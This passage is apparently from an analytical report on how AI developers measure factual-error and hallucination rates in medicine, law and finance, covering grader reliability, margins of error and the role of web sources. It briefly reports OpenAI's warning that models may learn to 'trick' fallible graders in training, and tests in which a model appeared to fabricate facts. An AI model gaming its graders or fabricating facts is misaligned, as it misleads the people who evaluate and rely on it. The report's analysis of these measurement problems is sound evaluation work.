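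A developer can therefore lower a model's response-level error rate by shortening its answers. If the tax answer had stopped after the £3,000 allowance, it would have contained no factual errors, but the user still wouldn't have known how much tax to pay. For this reason, Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of claims and the abstention rate alongside the score.

Shorter answers may have contributed to the August 2026 results. On HealthBench, OpenAI found that the new Sol's responses averaged 1,514 characters, 21% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922. If responses to the high-stakes prompts shrank by the same amount and lost claims in proportion, the share of faulty responses would fall by about 21%, or somewhat more if Sol dropped its least reliable claims. That is far less than the 68% reduction, so length is unlikely to be the main explanation. It may not have helped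 at all, since Sol's responses were 4% longer on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI describes no length adjustment for factual-error rates and does not give the number of claims per response in the text of the August card.

### Giving important claims more weight

Counting only major errors is a crude way to account for severity, because it gives every error a weight of one or zero. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses several levels instead. It compares two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority, the Zhuang. One answer gives the group's population as over 18 million when it is over 19 million, and the other names the wrong group. Each contains one false claim, but the second answer is clearly worse.

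MAD-Fact divides the grading between several copies of a language model. A "clerk" splits the answer into checkable claims. A "jury" of three, with different roles such as critic or news author, debates each claim over two rounds and can search the web. A "judge" then takes the majority verdict.

To set the weights, Ning and colleagues have three strong models answer the same question. A claim gets a weight of 4 if it appears in all three answers, 3 if it appears in two and 2 if it appears in one. Precision is the total weight of the true claims divided by the total weight of all claims. Suppose the allowance and the two tax rates in the tax answer have a weight of 4 each, the deduction for losses and the payment deadline 3 each, and the four-year limit 2. The total is 20, so the wrong tax rate gives a weighted error rate of 20%. If the four-year limit were the only false claim, the rate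 would be 10%. Without weights, it would be 17% in both cases.

This approach also measures recall, by comparing the answer with the combined claims of the three strong models. On 250 LongFact questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest of the nine models tested, had the highest precision, at 90.8%. It came last overall because it had the lowest recall, with answers that covered only 25% of the expected content by weight. GPT-4-Turbo came first, with a precision of 87.7% and a recall of 44.5%.

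The weighted scores correlated at 0.70 with ratings by two human reviewers. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the reviewers rated answers to only 50 questions and were not specialists. The weights also measure how often models mention a claim, not how much harm an error would do. A rare but fatal drug interaction could get a low weight because two of the three strong models left it out. False claims are a particular problem because good reference answers seldom contain them, so counting mentions would give even a dangerous one little weight. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes its expected facts from retrieved documents instead of other models' answers. This avoids relying on what the models learned in training, but makes the score depend on the search.

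### Margins of error

When testers calculate a margin of error, they should not treat claims from the same response as independent evidence, because a single misunderstood question can lead a model to make ten false claims.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct for this. The method starts with the ordinary variance, which treats all items as independent, and adds a term for every pair of items in the same group. Miller applies it to sets of related questions, but it works equally well for claims within a response. If every response has m claims, and r is the correlation between errors in the same response, the correction multiplies the variance by:

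1 + (m − 1) × r

The model described above makes ten claims per response and errs mostly on hard prompts. On 200 responses, or 2,000 claims, its 3% error rate has a 95% margin of about 0.7 percentage points if errors are treated as independent. But errors in the same response have a correlation of about 0.12, which roughly doubles the variance and widens the margin to 1.1 points. The correction can be much larger. In three real tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that it multiplied the standard error, and so the margin, by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05.

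The response-level rate avoids this problem if the prompts are unrelated and the model answers each one once. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, points out that repeated answers to the same prompt also form a group. It notes that researchers still mostly report test results without error bars.

Comparisons between two models are more precise when both answer the same prompts, because they tend to make errors on the same ones. Suppose 26% of one model's responses and 18% of another's contain an error on a set of 200 prompts. If the tester treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the difference is 8 points with a margin of error of about 8, which is barely distinguishable from chance. If the tester compares the results prompt by prompt and their correlation is 0.5, the margin falls to just under 6 points.

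*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard margin-of-error formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model makes no errors on 50 legal prompts, the standard formula gives a margin of zero, although the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

Relative reductions also have margins of error, which can be wide. If an old model gave 75 faulty responses to 300 prompts and a new one gave 24, the reduction would be 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 79%, treating the two sets of results as independent. A 62% reduction on the same test would mean about 28 faulty responses. If OpenAI's high-stakes set were that size, chance could easily explain the difference between Luna's 62% and Sol's 68%.

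## How graders decide what is false

A margin of error accounts for chance, but not for the grader's mistakes. If a grader misses one false claim in five, testing more prompts narrows the margin of error without correcting for the missed claims. How often a grader makes mistakes depends partly on whether it compares each claim with a reference answer written in advance, a set of supplied documents, or whatever it finds on the open web.

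### Three standards of truth

The invented tax answer in the previous section contained six claims, one of them false. Suppose one grader has a reference answer that gives only the £3,000 allowance and the two correct tax rates. Another has a leaflet that also gives the rule on deducting losses but leaves out the four-year limit and the payment deadline. A third searches the web and finds the right government pages.

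| Claim | Reference answer | Leaflet | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 is tax-free | Correct | Supported | True |
| Basic-rate taxpayers pay 10% | Incorrect | Contradicted | False |
| Higher-rate taxpayers pay 24% | Correct | Supported | True |
| Losses are deductible | Extra | Supported | True |
| Four years to report a loss | Extra | Unsupported | True |
| Tax due by 31 January 2027 | Extra | Unsupported | True |
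| Share counted as errors | 17% | 17% or 50% | 17% |

Graded against the leaflet, the answer has an error rate of 17% if only contradicted claims count as errors and 50% if unsupported ones count too. If the leaflet dated from summer 2024 and gave the rates of that time, 10% and 20%, the grader would pass the answer's one false claim and fail the true claim about the 24% rate.

Reference answers work best for short questions whose answers don't change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google benchmarks that includes 2,104 such questions. Three people checked each answer, and the team kept a question only if its answer was stable or the question specified a date. Many users' questions about tax or limitation periods would not qualify, because the answers change and the questions don't specify a date.

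The reference answer can also be wrong. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of questions about hospital records, used a grader that looked for keywords from the reference answer. The grader agreed with a physician on only 54% of 240 answers. Mistakes in the reference answers explained 63% of the cases in which the grader was too strict. Even where the reference was right, agreement was only 64%, partly because the grader rejected sensible, hedged answers that lacked the expected words.

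### A prompt that counts true claims as hallucinations

Few developers publish their grading instructions. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) published two sets in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*. They used these to test how language models adapted for finance answered questions from documents such as company filings.

Under the first prompt, the grader splits an answer into short claims and compares each with the documents. It labels each claim "supported", "contradicted", "unsupported" (no matching evidence) or "ambiguous". The prompt defines hallucinations as all contradicted or unsupported claims, and the hallucination rate is their number divided by the total. The grader never checks whether an unsupported claim is true, so the correct payment deadline in the tax answer counts as a hallucination.

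Checking a chatbot's answers only against approved documents makes sense for a bank that wants it to answer only from those documents. But the resulting rate measures grounding, which is whether the documents support the answers, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's factual-error rates.

The second prompt uses a reference answer and has a separate label, "extra", for claims that the reference doesn't mention. Only claims that conflict with the reference count as errors. The two standards gave opposite results on the effect of adapting the largest model for finance. Its error rate against the reference answers fell from 34% to 22%, but the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted rose from 10% to 16%.

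These figures may be unreliable. By the paper's own formulas, the shares of correct and incorrect claims can't add up to more than 100%, but for the original version of that model they are 87% and 34%. This may be because the language model is prompted to calculate the rates itself.

Caillaut and colleagues also found a grading failure. A document listed two figures for a company's net cash from operations, 5,641 and 9,108, without labeling the years. Asked for the 2023 figure, the adapted model replied "$5,641" and the original model gave $9,108 in a full sentence. The reference answer was $5,641 million. Both numbers came from the document, but the grader scored the short reply 0.20 for faithfulness and the long one 1.00.

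The models' answers scored 0.14 to 0.21 higher for faithfulness than the reference answers, so the team concluded that the reference answers were poor. But the cash-flow example suggests that the grader may mark down terse answers. If it does, and many reference answers are terse, some of the gap comes from the grader.

### OpenAI's grader with web access

In both the May and August 2026 cards, OpenAI describes its grader for the high-stakes prompts in one sentence, stating that a language model with web access identifies factual errors in the responses. OpenAI doesn't name the model, give its instructions or report checking its judgments against those of human experts.

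The GPT-5 system card from August 2025 gives the fullest account, which covers the public prompt sets on which o3 listed claims and checked them in batches. With each batch, o3 receives the user's prompt and the full response, and it can use one web page as evidence for several claims. It marks ambiguous claims, and those with inconclusive evidence, as "unsure". It records the web addresses, extracts from the pages and its reasoning with each verdict. To mark a claim false, it must explain how the evidence contradicts both the claim and the original response, so that a mistake in splitting the response into claims doesn't count against the tested model.

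The search instructions don't rank sources. They don't direct the grader to prefer a statute to a law firm's blog or to check when a page was last updated.

OpenAI checked a grader against people in 2025, but it was the one for prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted, and OpenAI reports that they agreed with it on 75%. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had, which made the company more confident in the grader. The card gives no examples of the disagreements and no count of how many went each way. It also doesn't say who the people were or whether any of them knew medicine, law or finance.

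The 75% agreement between the grader and the people is hard to interpret without knowing which claims the people saw. In the same test, the share of incorrect claims ranged from 4.5% to 12.9% across models. If 10% of a sample is false, a grader that marks every claim true will be right 90% of the time. So either the sample contained many more suspected errors than usual, or the grader and the people disagreed about more claims than the test counted as errors.

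Inspecting disagreements can't reveal a false claim that both the grader and the people accepted, and inspectors may defer to the grader if they see its reasoning. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether recommended products exist in a shop's catalogue, acknowledges this second weakness in its own check, because people labelled items on a form that displayed the grader's verdict. OpenAI doesn't state what its inspectors saw.

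### Agreement with physicians, lawyers and finance experts

When most claims are true, raw agreement can make graders look more reliable than they are. Two graders that each mark a random 10% of claims false will agree on about 82% of all claims. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

Physicians don't always agree on whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), they graded answers from five models and agreed on 80% to 89% of them, with an average kappa between 0.56 and 0.66 depending on the model, where 1 is perfect agreement. A factual-error rate in medicine would therefore vary somewhat even if physicians did all the grading.

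Language models grade best on narrow questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 3,864 specific criteria to check, and its verdicts matched those of trained annotators 95% of the time. Agreement varies more on broader judgements. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and a physician read the same 500 medical responses. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 on whether a response contained a confident error, but 0.42 on whether it misapplied medical terms.

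*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 across most of the studies that reported one. In the exception, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.78 when validating ordinary medical concepts but only 0.24 when researchers had altered them. This is worrying for fact-checking because subtly altered concepts are probably closer to the plausible falsehoods a factual grader has to catch.

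Graders can also be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared how four language models and clinicians graded 50 answers, and all four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Used alone, GPT-5.5 passed 17 answers that this clinician considered inappropriate, and agreement was low (kappa 0.26). Requiring all four models to approve an answer roughly halved the number of such cases and raised kappa to 0.56, though Grok alone did about as well. The clinicians judged whether answers were appropriate, which is a broader question than whether they were factually correct.

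*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from AI evaluators' ratings of the same real cases. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, because a grader that agrees well with them on factual completeness may not do so on safety.

There is much less evidence for law and finance. The check in *AdversaRiskQA* covered all three fields, but it used only 80 prompts and tested only judgments of whether an answer corrected a planted falsehood. The cash-flow example shows that a financial grader can fail, but not how often. A grader validated on medical answers may not be as good at spotting an overruled judgment or an expired tax rate.

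### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of faulty responses that it marks as faulty, and specificity is the share of error-free responses that it passes. Together with the true error rate, they determine the rate a tester will see:

Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 80% of responses that contain errors and 3% of those that don't. If an old model errs in 100 of 1,000 responses, the grader catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 27 of the other 900, so the measured error rate is 10.7%. If a new model errs in only 40 of 1,000, the grader catches 32 and wrongly flags about 29 of the other 960, so the measured rate is 6.1%. The true rate falls by 60% but the measured rate falls by only 43%, because the grader wrongly flags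 about as many responses as before.

If the tester knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the formula can run backwards:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is with an imperfect test. Applied to 10.7% and 6.1%, it recovers 10% and 4%.

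A grader that misses some errors but never marks a true claim as false lowers both measured error rates by the same proportion, so the relative reduction between them stays the same. False alarms, where the grader marks a true claim as false, make the reduction look smaller. They also become more likely as a response makes more claims. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of true claims independently, it will flag about 10% of error-free responses that contain ten claims.

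Real graders can be much worse than the one in this example. For a test of whether long answers stick to a supplied document, Cheng and colleagues compared candidate graders with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two models they chose, caught only 33 of the 68 responses that people had rated as ungrounded and wrongly flagged 42 of the other 252. It flagged 23% of responses, close to the human figure of 21%, because its misses and false flags nearly cancelled out. But if a new model halved the true rate of ungrounded responses, the rate measured by this grader would fall by only 14%.

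Testers need human-labelled answers to apply the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval. The interval has to reflect the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, which can be large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model's specificity was 0.968, based on 91 correct verdicts out of 94. With so few labels, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, a range too wide for measuring an error rate of 5%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

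OpenAI has published neither number for its high-stakes grader, so outsiders can't correct its figures. If the grader judged all the models equally well, and better than chance, the true reductions would be at least as large as the reported 62% and 68%.

### When the grader treats two models differently

The reported reduction can be too large if the grader's sensitivity or specificity differs between the old and new models. The next table starts with two cases in which the grader is equally good on both models, then shows cases in which its sensitivity or specificity differs.

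| Grader's behaviour | True rate | Sensitivity, old → new | Specificity, old → new | Observed rate | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same on both models | 10% → 4% | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 10.7% → 6.1% | 43% |
| Same, no false alarms | 10% → 4% | 0.80 → 0.80 | 1 → 1 | 8% → 3.2% | 60% |
| Misses more of the new model's errors | 10% → 10% | 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 10.7% → 6.7% | 37% |
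| More false alarms on the old model | 10% → 4% | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 17% → 4.2% | 76% |

In the third case, the new model is no more accurate than the old one, but its errors may be harder to spot, for example because it attaches a plausible citation to a wrong figure.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used exam questions with known answers to measure how a grader's accuracy varies with the model it grades. The measure was Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), on which a grader no better than chance scores 0. In biology, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers by one small model, Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 on another, Gemma 3. A second grader showed a similar gap, and the gaps were much smaller in mathematics. Applying the correction for grader error from one model to both could make the more accurate model look worse, with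 apparent confidence.

In OpenAI's April 2026 tests for deceptive behaviour, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms, and that these might affect the two models differently. The factual-error evaluations are separate from these tests, but they could have the same kind of problem.

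Published results can also change for reasons outsiders can't trace. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a relative reduction of 66%. Forlini reports that within hours these changed to 2% and 9.4%, a reduction of 79%, and then changed back. OpenAI did not explain this change. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini that grading settings, including a grader's tendency to vary between runs, are among the things that often change just before a launch.

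### Errors that the model and the grader share

A web search can lead the grader to the same mistake as the model. Suppose a model tells someone recently injured in Florida that they have four years to sue, because it found a law firm's page from before the law changed in 2023. If the grader searches for the rule, finds the same page and marks the claim true, the error isn't counted in the model's error rate.

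This matters most when a new model relies more on web pages than the old one did. For example, an old model might answer from memory and give 100 faulty responses in 1,000, of which the grader catches 80. A new model searches the web and gives 60 faulty responses in 1,000, but half of those come from wrong pages that the grader also relies on. If the grader catches 80% of the other 30, it finds 24. The number of faulty responses falls by 40%, but the reported number falls by 70%. OpenAI attributes part of Sol's August improvement to better use of sources, so this effect could be present in Sol's results, but nothing published shows how large it is.

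Models from the same family may share errors even without searching, because they learned from similar data. A grader may also score answers higher when they resemble its own. Cheng and colleagues used graders from two companies, Google and OpenAI, to reduce this bias. But adding graders doesn't help when they all make the same error. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* notes that the four graders on its own panel could agree and still be wrong.

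The evidence on family bias is mixed, and the direction of the bias isn't always obvious. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* found almost no difference between its grader's errors on answers from the same vendor and on those from other vendors. But that grader only had to match product titles to a catalogue, so shared beliefs about the world had little room to affect its grading. In OpenAI's public tests of 2025, o3 graded the answers and was also one of the tested models. Any preference for its own answers would have made o3 look better, yet gpt-5-thinking still made less than a fifth as many errors. In the August 2026 comparison, the old and new models both came from OpenAI, so a general preference for the company's models would have affected both.

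Training can also link a model to its grader. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI warns that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders when training rewards them for high marks. If a company trains a model with the same kind of grader it later uses for testing, the model may learn to avoid only the errors the grader catches. OpenAI doesn't state whether it uses its factuality grader, or one like it, in training.

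Some claims are difficult to check on the open web because the authoritative source is behind a paywall. Many medical journals and clinical reference works require a subscription, as do much market data and the leading legal databases, which warn lawyers when a later court has overruled a case. A grader without access might find the original judgment on a free website and approve a model's summary of it without learning that the case has been overruled. It might also mark a correct detail from a paywalled drug reference as false because it finds nothing to confirm it, or finds an older free page that contradicts it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its grader can read any subscription sources.

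## How sources change the accuracy of answers

Both a chat model and its grader depend on their sources. Web search makes answers more accurate only if the search finds the right page and the model uses that page correctly. A model with web access decides whether to search, writes a query, chooses pages from the results, reads them, combines them with what it learned in training, and cites its sources. A mistake at any of these steps can put a false statement into the answer.

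### One question, six steps

Suppose a first-time buyer asks a chat model in June 2025 how much stamp duty, the tax on buying property, they will pay on a £400,000 flat in Leeds. The correct answer is £5,000. Since 1 April 2025, first-time buyers in England have paid nothing on the first £300,000 and 5% on the rest, if the price is no more than £500,000. Until 31 March 2025, the tax-free amount was £425,000 and the price limit was £625,000.

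The model first decides whether to search. If it doesn't search and most of its training text predates the change, it may answer from memory that the buyer owes nothing, which was true in March but no longer is.

A model that searches has to turn the question into a query. A search for "stamp duty on £400,000" that leaves out "first-time buyer" leads to the standard rates, under which the tax is £10,000. Leaving out such details can be dangerous in medicine. Doctors generally advise against ibuprofen from 20 weeks of pregnancy, but a search for "ibuprofen adult dose" brings up the ordinary dose, even if the user said she was 30 weeks pregnant.

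The model then chooses which pages to use, which can change the answer. A calculator for Scotland, which has its own property tax, would give £12,750. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found a related problem when it asked six chatbots about news from six BBC regional services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. If this also happens with legal questions, someone who asks in Hindi about Indian tenancy law could get an answer based on pages written for readers elsewhere.

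A page can also cover the right country but be out of date. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors, left it to individual judgement whether people in their sixties should take daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. In 2022 it recommended against starting at 60 or older. Many pages still describe the 2016 guideline and may carry no notice that it has been replaced.

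A model that finds the right page still has to read it correctly. A page on stamp duty, for example, may show the rates before and after 1 April 2025 in neighbouring tables, and the model can take a rate from the wrong one. Medical papers are harder to read correctly. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a test in which Gemini and a GPT model drafted updates to a guideline on a rare lymphoma. The GPT model took the wrong data from studies 15 times and invented 12 studies. Gemini correctly reported 20 of the 23 specific study results in its drafts, and the GPT model 16 of 26.

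After retrieving sources, the model combines them with what it learned in training. If it takes the new £300,000 allowance from a source but the old £625,000 price limit from training, it will wrongly tell someone paying £550,000 that they get a discount. It can also apply a real rule to the wrong person. When Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked chatbots whether travellers need insurance, ChatGPT said it was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. That rule covers people who travel on a visa, which UK residents don't need.

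Finally, the model cites its sources. It might state the wrong amount of tax and link to the correct government page, or cite a real judgment for something the court never decided. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. If the model accurately quoted the 2022 aspirin recommendation or the one it replaced, the answer to the first two questions would be yes in both cases, so only the third could distinguish them.

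Chatbots differ widely in how well they cite sources. In a BBC-led study of answers about news, 72% of Gemini's responses attributed information wrongly or gave no source, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Perplexity and Copilot, according to Tech Brew (2025). The study also found that Perplexity wrongly said surrogacy was illegal in the Czech Republic, where no statute regulates it.

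### GPT-5.3 Instant with and without the web

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, both with web access and with only its internal knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports lower hallucination rates "compared to prior models". VentureBeat identifies the predecessor as GPT-5.2 Instant.

| Prompt set | Reduction with web access | Reduction without web access |
|---|---|---|
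| High-stakes (medicine, law and finance) | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| User-flagged conversations | 22.5% | 9.6% |

The new model hallucinated 26.8% less than the old one when both could search the web, and 19.7% less when neither could. Each percentage is a reduction from the old model's rate under the same condition, so neither compares a model that can search with the same model when it can't. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show how many hallucinations web search removes.

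Without the absolute error rates, we can't tell how much web access affects accuracy. The examples below apply OpenAI's two error reductions on high-stakes prompts to three hypothetical sets of old rates.

| Effect of the web on the old model | Old model, without → with web | New model, without → with web |
|---|---|---|
| Halves its rate | 20% → 10% | 16.1% → 7.3% |
| Makes no difference | 10% → 10% | 8.0% → 7.3% |
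| Makes it worse | 10% → 15% | 8.0% → 11.0% |

All three cases fit the published figures. In the first, the new model's error rate falls by 3.9 percentage points without web access and 2.7 with it, although the relative reduction is larger with web access.

If OpenAI used the same prompts with and without the web, its figures suggest that web access helped the new model more than the old one, or harmed it less. On high-stakes prompts, the ratio of the hallucination rate with web access to the rate without it was 0.91 times as large for the new model as for the old one (0.732 ÷ 0.803). On user-flagged conversations, it was 0.86 times as large. OpenAI doesn't give margins of error, and a difference of 9% could be due to chance.

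This fits OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.3 Instant is better at balancing web results with its own knowledge and over-relies on them less often. In OpenAI's example, when asked for the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 off-season, GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto, who had signed a year earlier, while GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker. A model that gives last year's tax threshold makes the same kind of mistake.

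### The same questions with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the absolute rates missing from OpenAI's announcement, though for other models and with a different definition of hallucination. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on coding. A language model playing the user then asks two follow-up questions, one after each answer, so every conversation has three answers. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

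In law, medicine and research, the team used 100 opening questions per field and sampled up to five claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims in total. The grader, based on GPT-5-mini, looks for the cited source and reads its full text if needed, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. For coding, the hallucination rate is the share of answers in which the grader finds any invented software packages or functions.

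These hallucination rates are much stricter than factual-error rates in some ways and more lenient in others. A true statement about a real case counts as a hallucination if the citation gives the wrong year, but an accurate description of an overruled case can pass because the grader compares the claim with the cited judgment.

The team tested two models both ways, GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

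| Field | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2 had the lower average error rate without web search, but Opus 4.5 had the lower average with it. In medicine, search cut Opus 4.5's error rate by 66% and GPT-5.2's by 34%, so the benefit differed between models even within one field.

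Search didn't lower GPT-5.2's error rate on legal prompts. The rate rose by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is more than three points even if all the claims are independent. Giving the model more time to reason had a larger effect, reducing its error rate without search from 33.5% at the default setting to 25.7% at the highest. This may be because many of the legal questions resemble bar exam questions, which test established rules that a model can learn from textbooks.

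The benchmark probably overstates how much search helps people who don't ask for citations. Models without search had to cite sources from memory, sometimes down to the page, which is much harder than stating a rule correctly. But the benchmark doesn't test the main advantage of search, access to new information. The medical questions came from guidelines published before 2023, and the research questions from papers published no later than 2023, so that the models were likely to have seen them in training.

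For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also separated claims whose reference didn't exist or was wrong from claims that cited a real source which didn't support them. With search, the first kind fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Subtracting these from the overall rates gives the share of the second kind. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 45.4% to 22.6%. For GPT-5.2, it fell only from 47.2% to 46.2%, so search helped the model find real papers but did little to make it describe them correctly.

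The team's explanation is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are mainly available as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which it could read. A model that finds a paper but can't open it can use only the search result and what it learned in training.

In law, medicine and research, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers. Tests with only one question per conversation would not detect either effect.

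The grader is more reliable at checking whether a source exists than whether it supports a claim. In the main check, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers. The grader agreed with them on 97% of references but only 88% of decisions about support. All ten answers were about research papers, so the check provides little evidence of the grader's accuracy on court judgments or medical guidelines.

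### Medical citations that don't support the answer

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested whether the sources that language models cite support their medical answers. Their system, SourceCheckup, generates medical questions and prompts a model to answer them with sources. It splits each response into statements, downloads the cited pages and uses a language model to check every statement against every page. A statement passes if at least one page supports it.

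One study tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that their sources didn't support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

Those last two figures imply that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses, as factual errors do. If each response had five statements and each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, 83% of responses would contain at least one unsupported statement, but fewer than half did. A patient who checks one citation and finds it sound therefore has some reason, though not a strong one, to trust the others in the same answer.

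In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references? (2024)*, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time on whether sources supported statements. That is accurate enough to detect a problem this large.

Some of the unsupported statements may well be true, but a patient can't confirm them by following the citations. All seven models are now old. The SourceCheckup rates can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 29% on medical guidelines because the questions and the standards of support differ.

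### When someone chooses the sources

Models answer much more accurately when a person has already picked out the right documents. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* tested models on 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology, asking each question four times. On its own, GPT-4o gave 313 correct answers out of 520, along with 147 inaccurate and 60 wrong ones. With a set of guideline documents to search, it gave 450 correct answers and 19 wrong ones.

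Giving the model documents reduced its wrong answers on the neurology questions by 68%, with no change to the model itself. Coincidentally, OpenAI reported the same reduction for Sol in August 2026. The neurology questions were unusually favourable because the documents contained the answers, but the result shows that errors can fall substantially without any improvement in the model. If two models in a comparison have different search tools, part of the difference in their accuracy may come from the tools.

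The same study tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that searched the open web. It answered 67% of questions correctly and 11% wrongly, far behind GPT-4o with the guidelines. The models differed as well as the sources, so this comparison doesn't establish how much of the gap was due to the sources.

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a comparison that better isolates the effect of sources. Reasoning and web search did little to help models judge political claims. When the researchers gave the models summaries of relevant articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Here, too, the supplied evidence often came close to stating the verdict.

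Good sources alone don't make answers accurate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that Claude had the highest average source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 25% for Gemini. Claude's rate on finance and markets was 43%. Typical errors were a share price off by a few dollars, a date off by one day, or a return since January given as the return over twelve months. Choosing a better site wouldn't prevent the last error, because a good financial site usually shows both returns.

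### Remembering, searching and reading

The FACTS suite, which Cheng and colleagues released in December 2025, tests these abilities separately. Its Parametric part measures how well a model answers from its training alone, without tools. Every answer is in Wikipedia, which is in nearly all models' training data. The team kept the questions hard by discarding any that at least one of five downloadable models could answer.

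The Search part has 1,884 questions that usually require several lookups, and every model uses the same search engine, Brave. One question identifies a medicine only by a database number and asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave it a special status for rare-disease drugs. The model must identify the medicine before it can look up the date.

In the Grounding part, the model answers without search. It receives a document, such as a legal analysis or a medical study, and is told to answer only from it. A response fails if any factual claim lacks support in the document or if the response is too vague to answer the question. A fourth part, on images, makes up the remaining quarter of the overall score.

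The next table gives the launch scores for six of the 15 models, with their ranks in brackets. All of them now have successors, and Kaggle, Google's data-science site, keeps a live leaderboard.

| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 69.0% (4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% (2nd) | 63.9% (13th) | 74.2% (1st) |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% (5th) | 77.7% (2nd) | 69.6% (3rd) |
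| o3 | 57.1% (4th) | 74.8% (4th) | 36.2% (14th) |
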